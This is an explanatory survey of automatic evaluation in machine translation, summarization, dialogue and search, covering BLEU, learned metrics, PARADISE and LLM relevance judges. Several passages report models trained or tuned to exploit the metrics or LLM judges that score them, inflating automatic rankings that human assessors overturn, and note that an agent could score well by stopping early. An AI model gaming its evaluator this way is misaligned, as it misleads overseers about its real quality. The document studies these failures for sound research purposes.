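Few researchers used BLEU cautiously. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 98.8 percent reported BLEU and 74.3 percent used no other metric, although researchers had proposed at least 108 supposedly better ones in that time. A growing share of papers based their conclusions on BLEU differences alone, without a significance test or human evaluation. Some also compared their scores with ones copied from earlier papers, without checking that those papers had split the text into words in the same way.

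The BLEU difference needed to predict a difference in human scores varies by language pair. In WMT's 2024 data, two English-to-German systems had to be 5.4 points apart for 80 percent confidence that professional translators would score them significantly differently. The required gap was 11 points for English to Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese to Chinese. Many researchers have assumed that readers will notice an improvement of 2 points, and a gap of about 1 point is usually enough for a statistically significant difference in BLEU. A team translating from English to German could therefore report a statistically significant gain of 2 points with little reason to expect that assessors would confirm it.

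These thresholds are rough, and the Spanish one is especially uncertain because predictions of this kind sometimes failed completely for systems left out of the calculation. Assessors may also have missed real differences because they judged too few translations. Even so, the thresholds make many of the published gains look doubtful.

### Metrics that learn from assessors

Learned metrics address the paraphrase problem. COMET uses a language model to turn the source text, the translation and the reference into embeddings, which are lists of numbers used to compare meanings. A further layer predicts a score from them. "Panel" and "committee" have similar embeddings, so a paraphrase can score well. COMET's developers trained the 2022 version on assessors' ratings from earlier WMT rounds (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation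 Systems*). Google's MetricX works similarly and predicts an error score from 0 to 25. Some versions of both metrics need no reference.

In WMT's 2024 tests, learned metrics agreed with assessors better than BLEU did, and their scores were easier to interpret. Reaching the same 80 percent confidence required a difference of 0.017 to 0.021 in COMET score in all three language pairs, while the required difference in BLEU score varied almost eightfold between pairs.

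But developers soon began to build these metrics into their systems. A system can generate eight translations of a sentence and keep the one with the highest metric score. If the scores are normally distributed, that translation will on average score 1.4 standard deviations above the average candidate. The improvement for readers depends on how well the metric ranks those eight. If the metric's scores for them correlate with assessors' scores at 0.3, the average gain on the assessors' scale is only 0.3 × 1.4, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

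This resembles picking the luckiest of 20 agents, except that a lucky agent's score drops on new tasks. A system that uses a metric to select its output does so for every sentence, so it keeps its advantage on that metric on any test set. Developers can also use the metric as a training reward, which teaches the model to write what scores well. In both cases, evaluators need a different kind of judge to find out how much of the gain is real.

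Learned metrics are poor at choosing among good translations. In Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, several of them picked the best of eight translations from WMT's 2025 round about one time in eight, the rate expected by chance. The best LLM judges succeeded 22 percent of the time for Chinese and 37 percent for Russian. *In the Blind* reports a better result for MetricX. Among the translations that assessors had rated best for each paragraph, MetricX's scores correlated with the assessors' at 0.50, compared with 0.17 for the COMET metric xCOMET and 0.07 for another, CometKiwi. That test compared translations of different paragraphs, which may be easier than ranking several translations of the same one.

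Choosing translations by metric score can also produce errors that any reader would spot. *In the Blind* describes how researchers generated up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents and used learned metrics to select one. In 145 cases, the selected translation was in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian. The metrics measured how well a translation matched the source, but not whether it was in the right language. Penalizing candidates in the wrong language eliminated these errors and barely changed the average metric score.

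### The 2025 reversal

WMT's 2025 organizers first published an automatic ranking that averaged five scores, two from LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three from learned metrics (MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi). In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that some teams had optimized their systems for these metrics, and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one.

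Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model, came first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. The final report gives the assessors' scores out of 100. The human rankings include the professional translation where there was one, and a range of ranks means that the assessors' scores did not clearly separate the systems.

| English to | Automatic rank | Human rank | Human score | Best machine score |
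|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 21 | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

The drop varied widely by language. Assessors placed the system near the top for several languages and near the bottom for Egyptian Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, reaching the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs.

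Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the difference. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards, a larger version of xCOMET and an LLM judge that worked like the two used in the ranking. Other systems that used metrics in training or selection also tended to rank lower when people judged them.

The separate scores support this explanation, at least for the learned metrics. For both Czech and Egyptian Arabic, all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher. Averaging five scores was supposed to limit the damage from any one of them, but it couldn't do so here because three shared the same fault.

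Bhojpuri seems to add only weak support. The organizers ranked systems there only by chrF++, a metric that counts shared letter and word sequences. It was not among the rewards, but its rankings can still differ from those of assessors. In Maasai, which the organizers ranked the same way, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on chrF++ and sixth with assessors.

For Egyptian Arabic, the automatic ranking put 90 of the 150 pairs of systems with different human scores in the wrong order, which is probably worse than a random ranking would have done. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that metrics without information about the target language are likely to miss. For Icelandic, the automatic ranking put only 13 of 152 pairs in the wrong order, but three of those involved Shy-hunyuan-MT.

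Despite the reversal, the system was the best entry among the small models with downloadable weights, and won that category in 10 language pairs. Training on metrics may have produced a good translator as well as an inflated score.

The automatic ranking also determined which systems people judged. The organizers could have people judge only about 18 systems per language pair, so they used automatic scores to choose them. The remaining systems kept their automatic rank as the official result. For Egyptian Arabic, assessors never saw 19 systems, which were excluded by scores that were worse than useless among the systems people did judge.

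### WMT's policy for 2026

WMT announced that for 2026 it would no longer use automatic scores to drop weak systems from human evaluation or publish a preliminary automatic ranking. Dynamic allocation would let assessors judge every team's main entry. The organizers kept the right to remove obviously broken systems and, if there were far too many entries, the worst of the systems entered without restrictions on size or openness.

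Automatic scores can still influence what assessors see, because teams use them to select their own entries. Wu and colleagues chose theirs with an LLM judge. *In the Blind* entered translations chosen mainly by MetricX. In the human evaluation, these were competitive with the strongest systems when the program had kept the output of a leading commercial model, and scored as much as 17 points lower when it had not.

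WMT also tested the metrics themselves against the new human judgments. *Hy-MT3* reprints the results for eight language pairs to show that Tencent's own LLM judge does slightly better than the official entries. The middle column gives average agreement with assessors across single passages and whole systems, and the last column covers whole systems only. The maximum for both is 1.

| Metric (2026) | Average agreement | Agreement on systems |
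|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.830 | 0.924 |
| chrF (shared letter sequences) | 0.746 | 0.890 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.736 | 0.862 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | 0.725 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET | 0.681 | 0.822 |

LLM judges are clearly ahead, but a version of BLEU surprisingly ranked systems better than the learned metrics meant to replace it. In the 2025 round, chrF and two other metrics that compare translations with a reference had already done best on single passages. Lavie and colleagues had no full explanation. Developers may now be optimizing for learned metrics rather than BLEU and chrF, which would make a high score on the older metrics a fairly reliable sign of quality again. If so, the older metrics will keep this advantage only as long as developers don't optimize for them.

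References are also becoming a problem. In 2025, human translations made the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so a system could lose points for being better than the reference. For 2026, WMT encouraged translators to edit machine output, and many language pairs had no human reference. *REBEAL* (2026) tested how errors in the references affect a ranking of nine systems. Five of the seven kinds of error hardly changed the ranking. But wrong names changed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems in the rankings by chrF and by BERTScore, which compares embeddings.

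Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) drops xCOMET and MetricX for its main test, on the grounds that they no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. LLM judges may lose that correlation too. In Tencent's main comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two judges and also received the highest average score. A judge built on a different model ranked it fourth, though the gap to first place was small.

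### Was it worth it?

The best argument for adopting BLEU is that translation campaigns kept paying human assessors afterward. NIST's human judgments exposed BLEU's failure in 2005. WMT's human judgments became the training data for COMET, and its assessors overturned the automatic ranking of 2025 within months. Assessors can be wrong too. In 2025, the correlation between assessors who scored the same control translations ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. But they make different mistakes from a metric, and no team can have them score its output thousands of times while training a model.

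This protection covered only systems that entered a campaign. Marie and colleagues' survey suggests that assessors never judged most published results. They also never judged the ideas that researchers dropped because BLEU went down. Some of those ideas may have been good, particularly if they led to freer translations or unusual systems. Nobody can count them, because abandoned experiments rarely leave a record.

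Adopting BLEU still looks worthwhile for everyday development, where a wrong score wastes one experiment and the alternative was usually to test far fewer ideas. It was a poor way to decide which system is best, because the differences that matter are small and teams have had ample opportunity to optimize for the metric. WMT's organizers paid for about 2,100 hours of human judging in 2025. Without it, the official winner in Egyptian Arabic would have been a system that assessors scored 3 out of 100.

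## Did summarization and dialogue fare any better with automatic metrics?

Summarization researchers had their own version of BLEU within two years, and dialogue researchers later borrowed metrics from translation and summarization. These metrics ranked summarization systems fairly well but barely correlated with people's ratings of dialogue replies. In 1997, developers of spoken dialogue systems had instead predicted users' satisfaction from whether the system completed the task and how much trouble it caused along the way.

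### ROUGE

In *ROUGE* (2004), Chin-Yew Lin introduced four measures that compare a system's summary with human-written references. The simplest, ROUGE-N, is the share of n-word sequences in the references that also appear in the system's summary. Unlike BLEU, it rewards a summary for covering what people included. The other three measures also count words that appear in the same order even with other words between them.

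Suppose the reference is "the river flooded the old town". The summary "the old town was under water" contains three of the reference's six words and two of its five two-word sequences, so it scores 0.50 on ROUGE-1 and 0.40 on ROUGE-2. The false summary "the river spared the old town" scores higher, at 0.83 and 0.60.

### The Pyramid method

People who summarize the same articles choose different facts as well as different words. The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2004, uses this disagreement to weight each fact. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes how assessors break several human summaries into content units, which are single pieces of information, however worded. A unit's weight is the number of writers who included it. A system's score is the total weight of the units in its summary, divided by the highest total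 possible with that many units.

Suppose four writers, A to D, each summarize some articles about a flood in three units, and two systems do the same.

| Content unit | Writers who included it | Weight | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river flooded the old town | A, B, C, D | 4 | yes | |
| Two hundred people had to leave | A, B, C | 3 | | yes |
| Repairs to the dam were overdue | A, B | 2 | yes | |
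| The mayor asked for aid | C | 1 | yes | |
| A school opened as a shelter | D | 1 | | yes |
| The railway line closed | D | 1 | | yes |

The best possible summary with three units has a weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. System X scores 7/9 (0.78) and Y scores 5/9 (0.56). If writer A's summary were the only reference, X would match two units and Y one. The counts would be reversed with only writer D's summary, so the choice of writer would decide which system won.

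Paraphrasing does not lower a summary's score, because assessors match units by meaning. But assessors have to find the units in every new summary, so the method does not save the cost of employing them. It also gives no credit for an important fact that none of the writers chose, much as a search pool gives no credit for a document that nobody judged.

### ROUGE's record in DUC and TAC

Lin compared ROUGE with assessors' scores from DUC, the summarization campaign. Several versions of ROUGE agreed closely with assessors on summaries of single articles. Agreement was weaker on summaries that combined several articles, but adding reference summaries improved it. Averaging scores over many summaries also helps. In DUC's 2004 round, each system wrote 100-word summaries of 50 sets of about ten articles.

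In *Mind the Gap*, John Conroy and Hoa Dang (2008) analyzed the rounds from 2005 to 2007, in which assessors also rated how well each summary met a stated need for information. ROUGE correlated very strongly with these ratings, both among systems and among human writers. But it did not account for the significant gap that assessors saw between the writers and the systems.

A metric can rank systems correctly against each other, and human writers against each other, but still miss the gap between systems and humans. Suppose systems' ratings on a five-point scale rise from 2 to 3 as their ROUGE scores rise from 8 to 12. A system scoring 13 should then get a rating of about 3.25. If a human writer who also scores 13 gets a rating of 4.7, readers value something ROUGE does not measure, probably whether the sentences fit together. A developer who relied on ROUGE would think the system wrote as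 well as the human.

ROUGE could also exaggerate the differences between systems. In *A Decade of Automatic Content Evaluation of News Summaries* (2013), Peter Rankel and colleagues used four years of data from TAC, DUC's successor, and found that the popular ROUGE-1 produced too many significant differences between systems that assessors would have considered comparable. Versions based on longer word sequences or grammatical relations were more accurate, but researchers had neglected them.

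*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, a language model given only a description of the task, with models trained on large collections of news summaries. People overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, although these scored lower on ROUGE. BLEU had failed in much the same way on the human-assisted translations of 2005. The models trained on news summaries had probably learned to imitate the style of the references, which ROUGE rewards. But the references can't fully explain the failure, because metrics that use no reference were also unreliable on GPT-3's summaries.

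### Replies in conversation

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested the borrowed metrics on casual Twitter conversations and on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. For each source, they took 20 conversations and collected five possible next replies to each: one from a person, one picked at random and three from different models. Volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The table gives rank correlations with these ratings.

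| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (sequences of up to two words) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the volunteers, against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On the Ubuntu data, no metric had a statistically significant correlation with the volunteers' ratings. The volunteers agreed well with one another, so the metrics did not capture real differences in quality.

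Liu and colleagues illustrate the cause with a conversation in which one person suggests going to a movie. In the reference reply, the other person refuses and proposes something active. A model's reply agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but they share no words and mean different things, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0. A translation has to keep the meaning of the source text, whereas a reply can accept, refuse, joke or ask a question. Adding references helps only if one of them resembles the model's reply, and Liu and colleagues expect that this would take far too many references.

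Some of the weak correlation on Twitter came from superficial features. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words, BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Replies at least six words longer or shorter than the reference scored 0.10 on BLEU-1, while the others scored 0.17, although the volunteers rated the two groups about equally.

The metrics could still give models very different scores. On Ubuntu, one neural network scored 0.58 on the embedding average and another scored 0.13, with tiny margins of error. A researcher could easily have reported this as a large improvement, even though the study found no relationship between that metric and people's ratings of Ubuntu replies.

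These results are not directly comparable with ROUGE's record in DUC. With 100 replies per source, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2. The correlations are also for single replies, while the DUC figures compare averages for whole systems. Suppose a metric correlates with assessors at only 0.2 on single replies, and differences between systems account for a tenth of the variance in reply quality. If the metric's errors are random, its correlation with assessors across systems will be about 0.90 once each system's score averages 1,000 replies. But some errors of overlap metrics are systematic. For example, a system whose replies are usually much longer than the references loses credit on nearly every reply.

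Liu and colleagues expect BLEU to do better in constrained dialogue tasks, such as turning a fixed message ("the restaurant is cheap and serves Thai food") into a sentence, because fewer answers are acceptable, but they did not test this.

### Predicting satisfaction without a reference

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) measures task success against a table of the information that the user and the system have to exchange, with no reference conversations. For a train inquiry, the table contains the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. In the paper's example, one system confirms every item and takes 23 utterances, while another takes 10, but they count as equally successful because both end with the same correct table.

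Evaluators measure task success with kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E)).

P(A) is the share of table entries that are correct, and P(E) is the share that would be correct by chance. If 79.5 percent are correct and chance would give 7.9 percent, kappa is 0.78. The full equation then subtracts the costs of the conversation:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ).

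Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the time taken or the number of utterances used to correct misunderstandings. N puts all the measures on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Users rate their satisfaction in a survey, and linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict those ratings. Evaluators can then score new conversations without asking users.

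Walker and colleagues illustrate this with 16 imaginary users, whose data give a weight of 0.40 for task success and 0.78 for corrections. The careful system has a higher average kappa than its rival, 0.83 against 0.66, but needs 27 corrective utterances per conversation instead of 10. Its average performance is therefore lower, −0.44 against 0.44. The equation explains 92 percent of the variance in satisfaction only because the researchers invented the data.

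### The DARPA Communicator evaluations

Real users were much less predictable. In 2000 and 2001, DARPA's Communicator program evaluated systems that planned trips by telephone. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) reports 662 conversations from the first year, when recruits called each of nine systems. In the second year, frequent travelers each used one of eight systems over six months, producing 1,242 conversations. After every call, users rated their satisfaction from 5 to 25.

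| Factor | Weight in 2000 | Weight in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy of speech recognition | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Time taken | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of the system's turns | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| User and system talking at once | – | −0.15 |
| Length of the user's turns | – | 0.04 |
| Variance explained | 38% | 27% |

The same four factors mattered most in both years, though their weights changed a lot and the researchers measured some of them slightly differently. Walker and colleagues attribute the poorer fit in 2001 to more varied trips and users.

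Explaining 27 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, higher than any overlap metric achieved in Liu and colleagues' study. But the equation was fitted to the same ratings it predicted. Hastie, Prasad and Walker (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation*, ran a stricter test on the 2001 data. They trained a model on 80 percent of the conversations, using only measures a program could extract, and it explained about 37 percent of the variance in the rest. However, the training and test conversations came from the same eight systems.

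The weights reflect what correlated with satisfaction, which may not be what caused it. Long system turns probably correlated with high ratings because a system that reads out flights speaks longer than one that keeps asking the caller to repeat a city. A system trained to maximize the equation's output might learn to be wordy.

### Carrying the equation to a new system

The savings from PARADISE depend on reusing an old system's equation for a new one, and the evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Peformance* (Walker, Kamm and Boland, 2000) found that its models generalized well across two systems. *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems* (Möller, 2005) found that changing either the users or the system's configuration significantly affected the predictions.

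The clearest failure involved two versions of one weather information system. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) had a person take the place of the speech recognizer in both versions, so that recognition errors would not dominate the ratings. A person also decided what the system should say in the first version, while a program did so in the second. The equations for predicting user satisfaction with the two versions had no factor in common. Satisfaction with the first version depended mainly on how often it had no data to offer. The second version was better at steering users toward data it did have, and this factor no longer mattered. The equations explained 58 and 26 percent of the variance, or 44 and 18 percent before the researchers removed outliers. Using the first version's equation to evaluate the second would therefore have meant scoring it on a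 fault that its developers had largely fixed.

Even for the same system, predictions for individual users were poor. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, found that the variance explained fell from 58 to 20 percent for a smart-home system, and from 47 to 24 percent for a restaurant guide, when they predicted the ratings of users who were not in the training data. Predictions of average ratings were much better. Predicted and actual ratings of the restaurant guide both dropped once the speech recognizer got fewer than about 80 percent of words right, and both were far lower for a synthetic voice than for recorded speech. The predictions missed a difference between the two recorded voices. PARADISE may therefore be useful for comparing versions of a system even when it cannot predict an individual user's rating.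 However, the training data included other users of the same versions, so this did not test predictions for a new system.

Combining data from several systems helped only a little. In *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts*, Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller (2010) pooled models from three sets of conversations. The correlation with users' ratings was at most 0.47, which they considered too low for practical use.

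Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) developed a PARADISE-style model for the Alexa Prize, a competition for systems that chat about almost anything. They note that success in social conversation is hard to measure, so other researchers had used conversation length to measure quality. In travel planning, by contrast, a long call had counted against the system. According to the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, evaluators now use PARADISE much less, partly because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

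### The more ways to succeed, the worse overlap works

Overlap metrics do worst on tasks where good outputs vary most. They ordered similar translation and summarization systems reasonably well but nearly failed on conversational replies. This pattern comes from separate studies that used different numbers of references and did not all compare whole systems, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment would be. Still, the pattern should hold because, as Liu and colleagues' example shows, an overlap metric gives a low score to a good answer that looks nothing like the reference.

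By analogy, open-ended agent tasks should be even harder to score automatically. Two good houses in the style of a Minecraft village may have no block in the same place, and two agents may build the same house through different actions. Scoring an agent by its similarity to one recorded solution would mostly measure whether it made the same choices.

PARADISE's approach suits agents better when evaluators can write down the required result. For an agent that books trips, they could check the itinerary, count minutes and unnecessary questions, and learn from users' ratings how much each matters. They would need new ratings whenever the agent or its users changed substantially. But no table of correct values can record whether a waterfall is beautiful, so the equation would have no measure of success for such a task. It would only penalize things like time and unnecessary questions, and an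 agent could score well by doing little and stopping early.

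## Can language models replace assessors in search evaluation?

Relevance judgments don't need a reference answer, unlike overlap metrics, which are little help when a task has many good answers. An assessor reads a topic and a document and decides whether the document is relevant. A language model can answer the same question from a short prompt, and since 2023 search researchers have been arguing about whether TREC still needs its assessors.

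### The case for replacement

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rejudge the 10,828 passages that assessors had judged for TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track, using a prompt with five sample judgments. This cost about $112, while the judgments for TREC-8 took more than 700 hours and cost about $15,000.

GPT-3.5's judgments of individual passages often differed from the assessors'. It labeled as relevant only 42 percent of the passages they had called relevant, and its kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.26. Two groups of people had reached 0.52 in a similar experiment. Yet both sets of judgments ranked the 63 runs in nearly the same order and put the same run first. The rank correlation (tau) on nDCG@10 was 0.86, not far below the 0.89 to 0.94 that Voorhees found between groups of human assessors. The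 model's judgments were slightly worse for telling runs apart, since a significance test separated 69 percent of the pairs, compared with 74 percent under the assessors' judgments.

Faggioli and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't get bored, isn't influenced by the documents it has just read, and can judge many languages. They don't recommend replacing human assessors, mainly because "LLMs are not people" and search engines exist to serve people.

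Paul Thomas and colleagues, who used language models to label search results for Bing, were more confident. Soboroff quotes their 2024 finding that the labels were "more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". A third-party labeler is someone who judges results for another person's search. Soboroff says they also found in that paper that the labels were as useful as crowd workers' but no better than those of a carefully managed, trained team.

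The strongest claim came from the organizers of TREC's RAG track. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer based on them.) In 2024 they used UMBRELA, a public imitation of Bing's method that prompts a language model to grade each passage. The organizers, led by Shivani Upadhyay, compared four ways of judging the search results:

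- UMBRELA alone
- assessors alone
- assessors judging only the passages that UMBRELA had let through
- assessors correcting UMBRELA's grades

The system rankings from UMBRELA alone and from assessors alone had a tau of 0.89 on nDCG@20. The two mixed methods agreed with the assessors no better than UMBRELA did by itself. The organizers concluded that UMBRELA could replace assessors when the goal is to rank systems and that human help brought no obvious benefit.

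### Less agreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalyzed the same data. Assessors had judged only 27 of the 301 queries, and the 75 systems included some weak ones that any judge would place near the bottom. Without the 15 weakest systems, tau was still about 0.84. Among the top 20 it was 0.51, which means UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about 46 of the 190 pairs differently. The system that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the assessors' ranking, and the system that the assessors ranked first was sixth in UMBRELA's.

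Some of this drop would occur with any second judge. The top systems had similar scores, and with only 27 queries, chance can easily reorder them. Clarke and Dietz also picked the top 20 by the assessors' ranking, so some systems probably made the list because they were lucky with those assessors. A fair comparison would need a second group of people to judge the same queries, which Clarke and Dietz didn't have. When Parry and colleagues had people rejudge an older collection, some leading systems also changed places.

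The reanalysis is therefore good evidence against using UMBRELA to rank the best systems, but weaker evidence that another group of human assessors would rank them better.

### When the system contains the judge

Clarke's team had also submitted a run to the track that was designed to exploit an LLM judge. The team collected the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The final ranking was based mainly on those comparisons. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under the assessors'.

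This is an example of circularity, the use of the same or a similar model both inside a system and as its judge. The team had set out to fool the judge, but an honest team has good reason to build a similar system. In another run, Clarke's team reordered the results of the organizers' baseline by a language model's grades. Under the assessors' judgments, the baseline ranked ninth and the reordered version fourth. Because language models improve search, developers will use them, and the judge's own model and prompt are an obvious choice.

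Clarke and Dietz reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's official grades, then scored the reordered results twice, once with those same grades and once with the assessors' judgments.

| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, runs reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The inflated scores are the clearest result. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA, which is nearly perfect, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors. The reversal among the top five is much less certain. Five systems make only ten pairs, and a tau of −0.40 means that UMBRELA and the assessors ordered seven of them differently. Sharing the same final step also made the systems more alike, so any two judges would agree less about their order.

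The simulation assumes that teams can reproduce the judge's grades exactly. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, matched only the judge's prompt. They had two small models grade documents with the UMBRELA prompt and kept those that either model graded 2 or higher. TREC's official retrieval scores also counted a document as relevant if its UMBRELA grade was at least 2. Nearly all the submitted documents would have counted if the grades had matched, but only 45.5 percent did.

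Models differ in how strictly they grade with the same prompt. In the team's development tests, one of its two models gave 76 percent of the documents a grade of at least 2, while GPT-5.5 gave 49 percent of them such a grade. Organizers can therefore reduce circularity by choosing a model that no participant uses. They have to keep the choice secret until they publish the scores, and then name the model, because readers can't tell from "UMBRELA" alone how strict the judge was.

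A judge may also favor text written by its own model, a bias called self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may in fact write better answers. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) avoids this problem by having three models judge the same answers. It planted false claims in the sources given to the writing models, and the judges checked the answers against the original sources. When an answer avoided the false claim, the judge from the same model as the writer flagged it 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two judges did, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. Some of the other judges' extra flags may have been false alarms, so the more lenient judge wasn't necessarily wrong. But a bias of this size could still determine which of two close systems ranks higher if only one of them shares the judge's model.

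### The ceiling argument

Soboroff worked on the UMBRELA study himself, but he argues that a language model shouldn't write the answer key even if it usually agrees with assessors. His argument has four steps:

1. Searching and judging are the same problem. Both come down to predicting whether a document is relevant, so any judge could also serve as a search system.
2. A score measures agreement with the answer key. If someone submitted the key itself as a run, it would get a perfect score, and nothing can score higher.
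3. A system that is better than the judge must disagree with it somewhere, and the scoring program counts each disagreement as the system's mistake.
4. Search systems already contain the best language models. If one of those models writes the key, a better model released next year will look worse than the old one.

Suppose documents P, Q and R are relevant to a topic. The judge accepts P and Q, misses R, and wrongly accepts S. The table gives three systems' average precision under the judge's labels and under the correct ones.

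| System | Ranking | Score from the judge's key | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the judge | P, X, Q, S, R | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Copy of the judge | P, Q, S, R | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Better than the judge | P, Q, R, S | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The judge's key correctly puts the weak system last, but it reverses the other two.

Soboroff encountered an extreme form of this problem in 2001, when he and two colleagues drew random documents from TREC pools and treated them as relevant. The best systems then looked as bad as the worst. Other researchers later explained why. A pool lists each document once, however many systems found it. In TREC-8, an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document, but only 3 had found each non-relevant one. Scoring with random documents rewarded systems for returning what many others returned, but the best systems did well by finding documents that others missed.

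### How much does the ceiling matter?

Human answer keys have the same ceiling, as Soboroff accepts. When Parry and colleagues scored human assessors as if they were search engines, the assessors fell well short of a perfect score. But an assessor who also wrote the topic has some authority over what counts as relevant, so a system that disagrees with them may be wrong about what they wanted. Disagreement with a language model only shows that the system failed to match another prediction. This defense of human keys is weaker when the judgments come from crowd workers, who are also guessing what someone else wanted.

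The third step shows that no system can outscore the judge, but two systems that are both better than the judge may still come out in the right order. Suppose the judge is right about a document with probability q, a system is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1).

As long as the judge is right more than half the time, a system's agreement with the judge rises with the system's accuracy. If the judge is right 80 percent of the time, a system that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.74 and one that is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.77. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so detecting it takes more topics. A perfect system scores 0.80, while a copy of the judge scores 1.00 even though it is right only 80 percent of the time.

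So the danger comes mainly from mistakes that the judge shares with some systems. Soboroff cites a study by Marwah Alaofi and colleagues, who found that the passages language models wrongly judged relevant often contained the query's words. A search engine that relies on matching words would benefit from that error on every topic. Clarke and Dietz cite a study by Krisztian Balog and colleagues, who found "a clear and substantial bias" toward search systems that use language models for ranking.

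Another objection is that grading may be easier than searching. A judge considers one passage at a time and can take as long as it needs, while a search engine has to find that passage among millions in a moment. Faggioli and colleagues expect developers to use much smaller models for ranking than organizers use for judging. Soboroff answers that if a model were such a good judge, developers would use it as the search system, and that making this practical is an engineering problem that will probably be solved. Clarke's reordered baseline supports him, since having a model grade the top of a list was already practical in 2024. However, reordering can't recover a document that the first search missed, so a judge can still measure how well systems find documents in the first place.

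Soboroff makes an exception for judges that have information the systems lack. If organizers train a model on assessors' judgments for the test topics, the model can measure systems that don't have those judgments. Faggioli and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that extra information doesn't solve the problem, because either people have to supply it, and the evaluation still depends on them, or a program can collect it, and a search system could do the same.

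### Testing the judges

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark for LLM judges from three TREC tracks held in 2025. In DRAGUN, systems write reports that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. In the RAG track, systems answer long, many-sided questions, and in RAGTIME, they write reports with citations. In the TREC setup, the LLM judges score these texts before the official judgments are public, so no model can have seen those judgments in training.

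The researchers tried two language models from 2024 and a simple program that doesn't use one. The program combines a keyword-search score, two measures of how many of the topic's words a text contains, and a penalty for very short or very long texts. The table gives each judge's tau with the official ranking.

| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME, overall score | RAGTIME, facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
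| No language model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

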